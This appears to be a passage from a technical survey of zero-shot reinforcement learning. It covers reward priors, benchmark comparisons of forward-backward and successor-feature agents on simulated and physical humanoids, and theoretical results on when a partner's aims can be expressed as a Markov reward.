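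The prior also determines which features are useful. Ollivier considers an agent that has only one feature and can jump directly between any two states. The agent goes to the state where the feature is highest or lowest, depending on the sign of z. Training to improve the average return then raises the feature at its highest point and lowers it at its lowest, so the gap between these two states and the others keeps growing. In the end, the feature is positive at one state, negative at another and zero everywhere else.

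With the ring's eight places and direct jumps between them, such a feature could be 1 at place 0, −1 at place 4 and 0 elsewhere. The agent then goes to whichever of these two places has the higher reward, ignoring the other six. If each reward is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, the agent earns 0.56 per step on average. A single cosine feature also sends the agent to place 0 or place 4, but the other places' rewards influence the choice. Under white noise, those rewards carry no information about the rewards at places 0 and 4, so the agent earns only 0.40. The narrow feature is better on average, even though it maps a goal at any of the other six places to the zero vector. An agent that saw all eight rewards and picked the best would earn 1.42.

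Ollivier shows that a prior favouring smooth rewards does not prevent this specialisation if the prior is Gaussian and gives every state a reward. Smoothness only affects which two states the feature distinguishes, usually moving them apart because neighbouring states have similar rewards. The result also holds approximately when the agent cannot jump directly between states, provided it can reach and stay in every state and the discount is close to 1. The analysis is less complete for several features, but the same specialisation occurs.

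Sparse priors, under which only a few states have a reward, favour broader features, because a feature that is zero almost everywhere would miss most goals. Ollivier therefore suggests training on a mixture of dense and sparse priors. This is easy to do, since average performance under the mixture is a weighted average of performance under each prior, so training can alternate between them. The argument is theoretical, and Ollivier says it is unclear how far mixing solves the problem. Another proposal is to penalise variation in performance between tasks, because average performance can be good even when results on some rewards are very bad. For a white-noise prior, this amounts to favouring policies that spread their time over more states.

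By the same analysis, there is no particular reason to expect forward-backward representations to be optimal when the prior is known. They are designed to describe the long-term future of many policies without an explicit estimate of how likely each reward is. That may be an advantage when nobody can state a sensible prior. But training the policies still requires some distribution of task vectors, which acts as a prior even if the designer doesn't think of it as one.

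### Training on tasks taken from behaviour

Methods usually draw task vectors uniformly from a sphere. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, argue that most of these vectors make poor training tasks. A policy's return is ψ · z, where ψ here is the discounted sum of features that the policy collects from the start. If ψ varies between policies along only 2 of its 50 dimensions, a random z has on average 4% of its squared length in those two. All policies then earn almost the same return on that task, so the agent can learn little from it.

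Bendib and colleagues express this as an exact result. For task vectors of length 1, the variance of returns across policies, averaged over tasks, is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d) / d

where the λs measure how much ψ varies between policies in each direction. With features of limited size, the sum stays bounded and the variance goes to 0 as d grows. This doesn't prove that learning fails, because a designer can restore the variance by multiplying z by √d, as forward-backward methods usually do. But rescaling also enlarges any errors in ψ · z, and it doesn't make the task vectors point in more useful directions.

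Their alternative, *behavioural task sampling*, takes the training tasks from the log:

1. Cut pieces of random length out of the logged trajectories.
2. For each piece, add up the features of its states with the usual discount, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the z under which that piece of behaviour scores highest.
3. Fit a smooth probability distribution, a mixture of Gaussians, to these vectors.
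4. Draw the training tasks from this distribution, and leave the rest of the method unchanged.

The logged behaviour may not perform the resulting task well. On the ring, walking from place 0 through place 1 to place 2 gives an arrow that points between places 0 and 1, slightly closer to 1. The best policy for that z is to go to place 1 and stay there, which may never happen in the log.

Bendib and colleagues tested the method on a simulated cheetah, walker and quadruped, with four movement tasks each and five random seeds. They applied it to forward-backward representations and to several ways of learning successor features. Performance rose by 20% on average, improving in 13 of 15 comparisons and staying similar in the other two. The difference was clearer with larger task vectors. When these had 750 or 1,000 dimensions, agents trained on uniform tasks nearly failed on the cheetah and the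 walker, while those trained on behavioural tasks remained fairly stable. This matters for the rank result because adding dimensions only helps if the agent can learn to use them.

When Bendib and colleagues mixed uniform tasks back in, performance usually fell. The test tasks were walking, running, jumping and the like, which they argue are typical because designers choose behaviours that are plausible for the body. Uniform tasks would be most useful for rewards unlike any logged behaviour, and the tests contained few or none of these. The results therefore show that the log was a good prior for this benchmark, which doesn't necessarily conflict with the advice to train on a variety of priors. Bendib and colleagues accept that their method may under-represent behaviour that is possible but rare in the log, and that it can't recover rewards outside the span of the features. They haven't tested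 it on tasks that involve handling objects.

### When the reward comes from a partner

A partner's reward may not resemble a draw from any of these priors. White noise assigns unrelated rewards to neighbouring places, but someone who dislikes a noisy corner of a room probably dislikes all of it. A smooth prior suits that person better, but it poorly fits someone who lets a robot go anywhere except onto one small rug. Sampling tasks from behaviour favours what the log already contains. People often ask for help with things that nobody has been doing, so the log may under-represent their requests.

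A good average is also less useful to a partner than to a researcher. A benchmark averages over many tasks, so an agent can fail completely on one in twenty and still have an excellent score. But a partner may have the same aims every day. If someone is equally happy with places 0 and 4 on the ring, the agent with two features computes the zero vector each time they ask, and its perfect record on single goals doesn't help them.

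## Measured performance on benchmark rewards

Researchers can't determine from theory how well a finite agent performs on rewards outside its span, so they measure it. They choose some reward functions, withhold them from the agent during training, and compare its returns with those of a *specialist*, an ordinary agent trained on only one of these rewards.

### The 2022 comparison

Touati and colleagues released the first broad comparison in 2022. It covered 11 methods: forward-backward representations and ten versions of successor features, which differed in how they learned the features. The agents worked in four simulated environments: a two-legged walker, a running cheetah, a quadruped, and a point that moves through a maze with four rooms. Each of the three bodies had four movement tasks, such as standing or running, and the maze had one task that averaged over 20 goals, for 13 tasks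 in all. They used logs from three exploration algorithms, RND, APS and Proto, and repeated each run with ten random seeds.

"Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?" compares zero-shot agents on each task and log with a specialist trained by TD3, a standard algorithm, on the same transitions with the task's rewards added. A zero-shot agent's score is its return as a percentage of the specialist's. If the specialist earns 500 and the zero-shot agent earns 400, the score is 80%, even if a perfect agent would earn 1,000. The score therefore reflects how much return the agent loses by learning from the log without the reward, not the share of tasks it solves. The forward-backward agent averaged 81% over all tasks and logs, and 85% on the RND log. Successor features with Laplacian features came second with 74%.

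On the Proto log, the specialist did badly on all four quadruped tasks. Touati and colleagues point out that dividing one rival method's returns by these low returns artificially raised that method's average. The forward-backward agent's mean return on these tasks was 222 with the Proto log, 606 with the RND log and 690 with the APS log.

The table below shows mean returns over the three logs, out of a maximum of 1,000. The random features come from an untrained neural network.

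| Environment | Forward-backward | Laplacian features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 640 | 594 | 225 |
| Cheetah | 533 | 419 | 311 |
| Quadruped | 506 | 449 | 534 |
| Maze | 482 | 570 | 16 |

Random features did slightly better than the forward-backward agent on the quadruped, so a high score there is weak evidence that a learned representation covers many rewards. The methods differed much more clearly in the maze, where Laplacian features did better than both.

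The ranking of the feature-learning methods is also less secure than it looks. Touati and colleagues gave the forward-backward agent a penalty that keeps the outputs of B distinct, but they tested several rival criteria as published, without one. One rival, which learned features by predicting the features of the next state, gave erratic results. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* reports that such prediction tends to collapse, and that a simple penalty against collapse makes it competitive with methods that estimate successor measures. But collapse can't explain every failure in the 2022 comparison. With the RND log, the same method scored only 30 on walking, even though a check of its features on the walker found no loss of dimensions.

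### Small and narrow logs

The logs in the 2022 comparison held millions of transitions from algorithms designed to explore. Most organisations that own a robot or a heating system have logs from a controller in normal operation. Jeen and colleagues tested agents on less suitable data. They used 17 tasks in four environments, with a robot arm in place of the cheetah. The logs came from RND, from an algorithm that seeks diverse skills (DIAYN), and from random actions, and each was cut to 100,000 transitions. Their conservative agent is the version that penalises high values of F · z for actions that are not in the log.

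| Log | Forward-backward | Conservative version |
|---|---|---|
| Full, RND | 389 | 390 |
| Full, DIAYN | 269 | 280 |
| Full, random actions | 111 | 131 |
| Full, all three | 256 | 267 |
| 100,000 transitions, all three | 99 | 148 |

The scores are interquartile means, which leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. With full logs, the forward-backward agent scored 71% lower on logs collected with random actions than on logs collected with RND. Cutting the logs to 100,000 transitions lowered its score by 61% and the conservative agent's by 45%.

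On the small logs, the forward-backward agent still reached 80% of the TD3 specialist's performance, which Jeen and colleagues note is close to the 85% reported in 2022 on the full RND log. The specialist also performed worse on the small logs, so the percentage doesn't show the drop in absolute performance.

The conservative agent scored 120% of the result of a specialist trained with conservative Q-learning on the same small logs, so knowing the reward during training isn't always an advantage when data is scarce. This result did not carry over to a second experiment, in which Jeen and colleagues used narrower logs from agents that had been learning a single task, and tested on that task. The original forward-backward agent failed on every log and reached 10% of the specialist's score. The conservative version scored 6.8 times higher, or about two thirds of the specialist's score. Jeen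 and colleagues suspect that the penalty needs more careful tuning on narrow data.

The second experiment's data is more like ordinary working data than the first's, but its task was easy for the agents because the log already contained many attempts at it. A new task requested by a partner would usually be less similar to what is in the log.

### Objects and camera images

Tasks with objects remain difficult even with the newer methods. In the comparison by Bagatella and colleagues, every method averaged well under 50% success on goal-reaching, and one-step FB still scored close to zero on moving a cube, despite its overall gain.

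Switching from body sensors to camera images lowers performance only slightly when the method is suited to images. On the control tasks, the switch reduced TD-JEPA's return by about 5% and the forward-backward agent's by about 30%.

### A simulated humanoid

*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* reports the largest test of rewards on a complex body, a humanoid with 358 numbers in its state and 69 in each action. Tirinzoni and colleagues trained FB-CPR, which combines forward-backward learning with 29 hours of recorded human movement, and tested it on 45 rewards and 50 target poses. For each reward and pose, they also trained a TD3 specialist from scratch in the simulator and kept the best of five runs.

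| Agent | Mean return on rewards | Poses reached |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 specialists | 249.7 | 98% |
| FB-CPR, larger version | 179.9 | 66% |
| Planner without a learned model | 178.5 | 73% |
| FB-CPR | 151.7 | 48% |
| ASE, another zero-shot agent | 105.7 | 22% |
| Diffuser, a learned planner | 85.3 | 14% |

On average across the rewards, FB-CPR reached 61% of the specialists' return, and the larger version reached 72%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 81% from 2022, because the specialist in that comparison had to learn from the same fixed log as the zero-shot agent, while each specialist compared with FB-CPR could practise its one task in the simulator as needed.

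The planner in the table is an "oracle", meaning it did not need a learned model of the environment. It took at least 30 minutes to compute a 300-step episode, which is ten seconds of movement. FB-CPR took about 12 seconds: 7 to compute rewards for the sample states, 3 to find the task vector and 2 to run the policy. Acting "immediately" on a new reward therefore means acting after about ten seconds here. The larger version of FB-CPR matched the planner's return on the rewards.

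Tirinzoni and colleagues also asked 50 people to watch video clips of FB-CPR and TD3 and judge whether each agent had solved the task and which one moved more naturally. On the reward tasks, the raters judged that the two agents succeeded at similar rates, despite the gap in return. They found FB-CPR more human-like in 83% of cases and TD3 in 4%. For the poses, the figures were 69% and 6%.

Tirinzoni and colleagues attribute the difference to incomplete rewards. A formula for moving forward may reward speed without specifying how the body should move. TD3 exploits that freedom, while FB-CPR moves in ways it learned from the recordings. For anyone who wants ordinary human movement, then, a return 39% below the specialist's isn't necessarily a failure. But the raters did not set the tasks, and the question about naturalness favours an agent trained to imitate people. Someone who wants an unusual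 movement might prefer the specialist.

FB-CPR's results also depend on practice in the simulator. Tirinzoni and colleagues trained an offline forward-backward agent on a fixed log of all 30 million transitions from one FB-CPR training run, for the same number of steps. The offline agent did substantially worse than FB-CPR. A large and varied log was therefore not enough to reproduce the result under the stricter definition of zero-shot reinforcement learning, in which the agent can't gather its own data.

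### Physical robots, missing information and changed dynamics

*BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) adapted FB-CPR to the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. In the simulator, 463 numbers describe the body's full state. The real robot's sensors supply only 64, covering its joints, its rotation and the direction of gravity. Under this *partial observation*, different states can produce the same readings. *BFM-Zero* therefore also gave the policy its last few readings and actions, which help it estimate what the sensors don't measure. The networks that evaluate the policy during training still received the full state.

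The physical robot also moves differently from the simulated one, so Li and colleagues varied the masses of body parts, friction and other properties during training, and sometimes pushed the simulated robot. They compared the resulting agent with an idealised one that always had the full state and fixed dynamics. They then moved the agent trained with these variations to a second simulator. Returns can reach 500, and lower errors are better.

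| Agent and test | Return on rewards | Tracking error | Pose error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full state, fixed dynamics | 299.3 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Robot's sensors, varied dynamics | 221.9 | 1.10 | 1.14 |
| The same agent in the second simulator | 207.3 | 1.08 | 1.10 |

The return on rewards fell by 26% between the first two rows, while the tracking error rose by 2.5% and the pose error by 11%. Li and colleagues changed the observations and the dynamics together, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed. The return fell another 7% in the second simulator, which suggests that the training prepared the agent fairly well for moderate changes.

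Li and colleagues offer two reasons why performance suffered most on rewards. Many of their rewards are sparse, so a small error in movement can lose the agent the entire reward. They also suspect that the step that computes the task vector contributes, because it uses states recorded under varied dynamics. When they repeated this step with different random samples, results for walking at a set speed were fairly consistent, but a few of the task vectors for standing still gave very poor results.

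Li and colleagues tested a larger change in dynamics by fixing a 4 kg weight to the real robot's torso and having it stand on one leg. With the original task vector, it lost its balance and hit something within five seconds. After they searched for a better task vector, it stood for more than 15 seconds. The policy network stayed the same, so it already contained a suitable behaviour, but the improved result isn't zero-shot because finding that behaviour took trial and error after the task was known.

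Li and colleagues tested the agent qualitatively on a few selected tasks, using the unmodified robot. Given rewards for speed, pelvis height or wrist height, the robot walked in different directions, sat, crouched and raised its arms. Adding two rewards together made it walk backwards with its arms raised. A single reward for raising the arms produced several different poses, depending on which sample of states the researchers used to compute the task vector. Repeating a request might therefore produce a different movement that still satisfies the reward.

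*P-BFM* (2026) gives the same model of robot a depth camera so that, unlike the earlier agents, it can see what lies ahead. In one demonstration, a reward for forward speed and pelvis height made the robot walk over stair-like terrain and adjust its steps to the changes in height. But the reward still concerned the robot's own body, and one successful demonstration does not show how often the robot fails.

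### What the test rewards asked for

The movement rewards in the 2022 comparison came from an existing public suite, so Touati and colleagues could not choose rewards that suited their method. They also tuned their settings by hand on the walker alone and reused them for the other two bodies. Both choices make the result more credible. The rewards are simple and *dense*, meaning that the agent earns something for partial progress. For the cheetah, the reward rises in proportion to speed, up to 2 metres per second for walking and 10 for running, with matching rewards for going backwards. The walker's rewards combine an upright torso and a minimum height with speed or spin.

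The developers of the humanoid agents wrote their own test rewards, which was legitimate because no standard set for humanoids existed. But developers tend to think of tasks that the body can do and that the training might cover. Li and colleagues modelled their 24 rewards on those of Tirinzoni and colleagues. Their list covers standing, walking in several directions, turning, sitting or crouching, and raising the arms, plus eight combinations. Some specify a narrow range, such as a pelvis height between 50 and 65 centimetres.

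Some tests are also close to what the agents practised. In 2022, half of the training task vectors stood for reaching a random state from the log, and the maze test consisted of reaching 20 goals. In an experiment with one training run per setting, Li and colleagues replaced their collection of human movements with another, and performance on rewards fell. They believe the original collection matched most of their test tasks better. The benchmark score therefore partly measures how well the recorded movements fit the rewards.

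These experiments suggest that a pretrained agent can often perform a new task without further training if the reward depends on the agent's own speed, height or posture and the training data contains suitable movements. Its measured performance varies with its body, the training data and the specialist agent used for comparison.

The results provide much less evidence about rewards that combine a target with something to avoid. None of the movement rewards described above resembles the ring's reward of 1 at place 2 and −3 at place 1. Li and colleagues scale their rewards to lie between 0 and 1, which would still allow a reward like the ring's. Adding 3 to every place's reward and dividing by 4 gives 1 at place 2, 0 at place 1 and 0.75 elsewhere, with the same best policy. They could have included a reward of this kind that penalizes certain states of the robot's body, but not one that penalizes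 breaking a fragile vase, which their robot can't sense.

The averages also don't show how often a partner should expect the agent to fail. Even if the 45 humanoid rewards were a random sample of people's requests and the agent satisfied every one, its true failure rate could plausibly be 6%. An agent with that failure rate has about a 6% chance of passing 45 in a row. In fact, the rewards are not a random sample, and the agent did not perform perfectly on them.

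Every benchmark also starts with a finished reward formula. Li and colleagues computed task vectors from 400,000 states with their correct rewards. A program, rather than a person, calculated these rewards. That is easy once a researcher has decided that crouching means a pelvis about 25 centimetres above the ground. A person who asks a robot to keep out of the way has not defined the task that precisely, and may not have a single number in mind for each state.

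## Whether a partner's aims form a reward function

A reward function can describe a partner's aims even if the partner has no numbers in mind, as long as some assignment of numbers would reproduce their preferences. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that any goal or purpose can be understood as trying to make one number, the total reward an agent expects to receive over time, as large as possible. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out which preferences make the hypothesis true.

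### Five conditions on preferences

Bowling and colleagues describe a partner's aims as a ranking of *histories*, which are sequences of observations and actions, and of lotteries over histories. They prove that a *Markov* reward, one that depends only on the latest step, can reproduce the ranking if and only if the ranking meets five conditions, each of which rules out some preferences a person might have.

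- *Completeness*: the partner can compare any two lotteries, even if only to be indifferent. Someone who can't weigh justice against mercy violates this. They aren't indifferent, because a little more of one would not settle the choice.
- *Transitivity*: preferences don't run in circles. No three numbers can represent a partner who prefers place 1 to place 2, place 2 to place 3, and place 3 to place 1.
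- *Independence*: mixing two options with the same chance of a third leaves their order unchanged. Suppose a partner wants errands done quickly but accepts at most a 10% chance of a broken vase. A fast run breaks the vase 15% of the time, so they choose a slow run that never does. If a coin toss then decides whether the robot runs at all, the fast run's risk falls to 7.5%, and they switch to it.
- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Someone who would not accept any risk of injury (C), however small, to have a room cleaned quickly (A) instead of slowly (B) has no such gamble.
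- *Temporal indifference*: adding the same first step to two futures multiplies the difference in their value by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, that depends only on that step. Someone who wants supper wherever they did not have lunch violates this, because lunch in the kitchen makes them prefer the garden and lunch in the garden makes them prefer the kitchen.

The first four conditions are the classical axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which guarantee a utility u for every history. They already allow a reward of a kind, namely the increase in utility that each new step t brings:

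r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

These increases add up to the utility of the complete history, but computing them requires remembering everything that has happened. The fifth condition removes the need for memory, because the utility then satisfies

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

This has the same form as the return of an ordinary agent, except that γ may vary from step to step. A zero-shot agent learns its successor measure with one fixed discount, which has to match its partner's. With rewards of 10 at place 3 and 6 at place 7, the ring agent's discount of 0.5 sends it from place 0 to place 7, as before. A partner with a discount of 0.9 would want it to go to place 3, which is worth 81 to them, compared with 60 for place 7. They could get the agent to go there only by overstating their reward. For the agent to head to place 3 from every place, the reward there would have to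 be above 48.

Bowling and colleagues also prove a version for a designer who observes more than the agent does and sends it a reward at every step. A zero-shot agent receives its reward function once, at the start, so that function can depend only on what the agent itself observes.

### Sets of acceptable behaviour

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) start from behaviour instead of histories. They define a task as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies or a partial ranking of trajectories, and prove that each definition allows tasks that no Markov reward can capture.

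The paper's smallest interesting example has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that choose a different action in each state. For example, a robot might alternate between two rooms and either ring a bell or flash a lamp in each. Its partner accepts only the two policies that use each signal in exactly one room. If a reward made both of these policies optimal, ringing and flashing would both be optimal in each room, so the unacceptable policy of ringing in both rooms would be optimal too. Similarly, no reward function can express "always move in the same direction" on the ring of places, because a reward that makes both "always right" and "always left" optimal also makes turning back at place 3 optimal.

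Richer languages can express such tasks. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that temporal logic and *reward machines*, whose rewards also depend on a small internal memory, can rank the two mixed policies above the two uniform ones. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that several Markov rewards together can always characterise a set of deterministic policies. For the two rooms, one reward could count rings and another flashes, with a minimum required for each.

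Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It computes how often each acceptable policy visits each state, with later visits discounted, and does the same for every policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action. A linear programme then looks for a reward that makes the acceptable policies equally good and the others worse. They tested the algorithm on 200 random sets of acceptable policies per setting, usually in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and such sets became more common as the acceptable policies grew less alike.

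Random sets of policies are not a sample of what people want, though, and a partner may need only one acceptable policy. The policy "bell in the first room, lamp in the second" has a simple reward of its own, which is 1 for each of those two actions. The result matters more when the agent can't find the best policy and must choose among worse ones, because its reward may rank them wrongly.

Even the simple reward depends on actions, whereas most of the agents described so far compute their task vectors from rewards on states alone. On the ring, such an agent can't be told to keep circling to the right, because staying at the place with the highest reward always earns at least as much. Circling earns the same amount only if all places have the same reward.

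In a second counterexample from Abel and colleagues, the only acceptable policies are those that would choose a particular action in a state they never reach. A partner might similarly care what a robot *would* do in an emergency that never happens. Bowling and colleagues exclude such aims by assuming that policies that produce identical histories are equally good.

### History, risk and variety

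Some aims that violate temporal indifference become Markov if the state includes more information. In the two-room example, remembering the last signal is enough. A designer can add this memory before training, but a pretrained agent's networks have fixed inputs, so adding it later usually requires retraining.

Suppose a partner asks a robot not to visit the same room twice. On the ring, the state must then include the set of places already visited, which raises the number of reachable states from 8 to 232. In a building with 20 rooms that all connect to each other, the number exceeds 10 million. The designer can reconstruct the visited rooms from a log of complete trajectories, but not from a log of separate transitions. The log must also cover many combinations of current room and past visits.

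The partner could instead leave the agent unchanged and send a new reward after each move, with a penalty on every room visited so far. This requires only a new task vector, but the agent doesn't account for future penalties. Suppose the room to its left gives a reward of 1.5 on a first visit and three rooms in a row to its right give 1 each. With a discount of 0.5, going right earns 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 1.75, more than the 1.5 from going left. But the agent assumes that the left room will keep giving 1.5, so it values that room at 3 and the first room on the right at 2. It goes left and can't leave without breaking the rule against revisiting rooms.

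A risk-averse partner is harder to accommodate. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses to receive 0 or 1 more. Suppose its partner values the average total minus four times the variance. The best policy is to choose the opposite of the first reward, which makes the total exactly 1 and scores 1. Always choosing 1 has a higher average of 1.5 but a variance of 0.25, so it scores 0.5. The agent therefore has to remember the first reward to choose well. Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to temporal indifference and note that adding information to the state solves it.

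This makes the best policy expressible, but not the partner's whole ranking. A certain total of 1 scores 1, a certain total of 0 scores 0, and a fair coin toss between them scores −0.5. The independence axiom requires the coin toss to rank between the other two, so no reward function can reproduce this ranking, whatever the state includes. For a partner who values, say, the square root of the total, adding a running total to the state is enough, because the average of a square root is still an expected utility.

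But a zero-shot agent's running total depends on a reward that is unknown during training. The designer would have to add a running sum of every feature, so an agent with 50 features would need 50 extra inputs, and its new features would have to represent nonlinear functions of those sums. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives exact conditions for when a Markov reward can express risk-sensitive tasks, multi-objective tasks, and "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent is able to do, such as always being able to return to its starting point.

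A partner who wants variety may want the robot to spread its time across the rooms on every outing. The state can then include a count of visits to each room, but the number of possible counts grows quickly. Ten visits can be divided among eight rooms in 19,448 ways, though many of these can't occur on a ring. Another partner, such as a park manager, may only want the robot's paths to be evenly worn over a year. This partner is indifferent between the left path and the right path but prefers a coin toss between the two to either one. That preference violates the independence axiom, so enlarging the state doesn't help.

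### Rewarding the whole pattern of visits

The park manager's aim concerns the distribution of visits as a whole. An ordinary return is a weighted sum of the visits, as in Q = M r. A *general utility* can be any differentiable function f(M) of the visits, such as their entropy, which is highest when the visits are evenly spread. It can also measure similarity to a demonstrator's visits, or express an aim like that of the partner with the vase, who wants a high reward subject to a limit on expected damage.

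Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, use a minimal example to show why ordinary forward-backward agents can fail at such aims. The environment has one state and two actions, and the goal is to use both actions equally. Whatever its task vector, an exact forward-backward agent can choose the action with the larger reward, in which case each of its policies always repeats one action and has an entropy of 0, the minimum. The best policy chooses at random with equal probability, for an entropy of log 2, or about 0.69. When the rewards are equal, this policy is optimal, but so is every other policy, and nothing makes the agent pick it.

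Soft FB changes how the agent chooses actions. During training, the agent maximises reward plus the entropy of its own choices, and each policy takes the form

π_z(a | s) ∝ exp( F(s, a, z) · z + H(s, a, z) )

where H is the discounted entropy of the policy's future choices. Actions with higher values are more likely, but none has zero probability. The factorisation of M into F and B stays the same. After a change of scale, the length of z, between 0 and 1, controls how random the policy is. At 0 it chooses uniformly, and near 1 it is almost deterministic.

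Bagatella and colleagues prove that, with exact training, this family contains a nearly optimal policy for every general utility:

1. Take any policy π that gives every action some probability, and let the reward be r(s, a) = log π(a | s). To make the agent choose between two actions with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, the rewards are −0.36 and −1.20.
2. With this reward, the reward-plus-entropy score of any policy is minus its discounted divergence from π. The highest possible score is 0, and only π itself reaches it in the states it visits. The family therefore contains π.
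3. The best policy for f may give some actions zero probability. Replacing it by a uniform choice a fraction α of the time removes the zeros and changes the discounted visits by at most 2α/(1 − γ), when the visits sum to 1.
4. Since f is continuous, a small enough α makes the loss as small as desired.

The proof shows that a suitable z exists but not how to find it. In their small test environment, Bagatella and colleagues sample 1,024 task vectors, estimate each policy's visits, compute f and keep the best. This search requires no new learning, but it doesn't meet the standard of instant extraction. It also needs accurate estimates of the visits, which F · B often doesn't provide. Training a separate generative model to sample future states gives better estimates but requires more computation before deployment.

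In the small environment, the agent's first action moves it to a point on a plane, where it stays. The scores below use the separate model for both agents and are averages over three seeds.

| Objective | Forward-backward | Soft FB |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Reaching a goal | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Imitating a deterministic agent | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Imitating a random agent | 0.77 | 0.83 |
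| Even exploration | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Reward under a constraint | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Robust reward | 0.79 | 0.96 |

Soft FB's gain on exploration is clear. Its constrained score has a margin of ±0.52, so we can conclude only that it sometimes succeeds, and it scored 0 without the separate model.

On larger simulated bodies, soft FB's gains depend heavily on whether the utility counts actions. For the walker, the entropy of visited states and actions rose from 9.86 to 18.01, but the entropy of visited states alone rose only from 12.56 to 13.97. In the maze, the difference for states alone was within the margin of error. Soft FB therefore makes the agent's actions much more varied but the places it visits only somewhat more varied, and a partner who wants a robot to cover a building cares about the places. On ordinary rewards, soft FB matched the original agent once its randomness was set low,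 and did better on the quadruped.

General utilities don't help the partners who care about repeated visits or risk, because average visits leave out the order of events. A robot that tosses a coin each morning to choose the bell or the lamp for the whole day has the same average visits as one that tosses a coin before every signal. Someone who wants variety within each day would notice the difference. The exploration score of 0.90 has the same limitation, since in any single run that agent picks one point and stays there.

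### Rewards that fit any behaviour

These results concern sets, rankings and whole distributions. For a single fixed policy, the difficulty is instead that a suitable reward always exists. If every state has a reward of 0, all policies are optimal, including the partner's.

Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, prove a less trivial version for a two-player game in which one player maximises the task reward and the other maximises a hidden reward of their own. They show that for any fixed policy of the second player, some hidden reward makes that policy part of a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of policies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. The proof chooses the first player's best response to the fixed policy, treats the first player as part of the environment, and then constructs the hidden reward for the remaining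 single-player problem.

The proof, like soft FB, adds entropy to each player's objective, so a constant reward no longer fits every policy. The construction makes the difference between two actions' values proportional to the difference between their log-probabilities. It therefore works only if every action has nonzero probability, since the logarithm of 0 is infinite. The reward for the most likely action in each state can be chosen freely, so many rewards fit the same policy.

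Yu and colleagues use the lemma to generate varied training partners for a cooking game, which requires only that every behaviour correspond to some reward. But the lemma covers only partners whose actions depend on the current state alone. Representing a partner who adapts to the agent's earlier actions requires a larger state or a different model.

The lemma is little help to someone who wants to assist the partner, because a reward that merely fits past behaviour doesn't reliably indicate what the partner would want in a new situation. The theorem of Bowling and colleagues is stronger. Its reward must match the partner's preferences over all lotteries, including ones the partner never faces, and is therefore unique up to a positive factor. An observer who sees only behaviour doesn't have access to those preferences.

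### Separating goals from mistakes

People also make mistakes, so their behaviour may not be optimal for what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward into a policy and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy p(R). Suppose a partner on the ring walks from place 0 to place 2 and stays there. At least three explanations fit:

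| Planner | Reward at place 2 | How an agent could help |
|---|---|---|
| Always finds the best policy | 1 | Bring the partner to place 2 |
| Always finds the worst policy | −1 | Keep the partner away from place 2 |
| Walks to place 2 whatever the reward | 0 | Nothing makes a difference |

Watching the partner in more environments doesn't help, because each explanation can be extended to fit the new behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem on corrupted rewards to show that if nothing is known about the reward, then whatever policy the agent follows, some reward makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

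When theories fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward, and find that this preference doesn't identify the right explanation. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only a few extra symbols, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the true one. The explanation in which the planner ignores the reward is even simpler, since it contains little beyond the policy. A realistic explanation is longer because it has to include details such as why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

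The claim about realistic explanations is a conjecture that Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments, and program length depends on the choice of programming language. But the argument about reversal doesn't need the conjecture, and it shows that simplicity isn't enough to distinguish a person's goals from their opposites. People still often agree about what others want and where they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs, not derived from observation alone, about which goals and mistakes are likely. An agent would also need such assumptions to infer what a person wants.

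Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, consider a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and has to choose between two short clips of its movement. One shows a single step to the left, and the other shows two steps towards the treasure. If the person wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left re-enters on the right, they may prefer the first clip. An agent that assumes the person's beliefs are correct would then wrongly infer that they want the robot at the left edge.

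Marklund and Van Roy instead explain each choice by the *bootstrapped return*:

score = Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(s_T)

The sum is the reward within the clip, and V is the person's estimate of what will follow from the clip's last state, s_T. The false belief about the edge affects V but not r. They prove that if r and V reproduce all of the person's preferences between clips, then r expresses the person's goals. The proof assumes that the person judges each clip by the future they imagine after it, and that the starting point of this imagined future eventually stops mattering. Under these assumptions, the person's beliefs change the learned reward only by a constant, which doesn't affect their preferences over endless futures.

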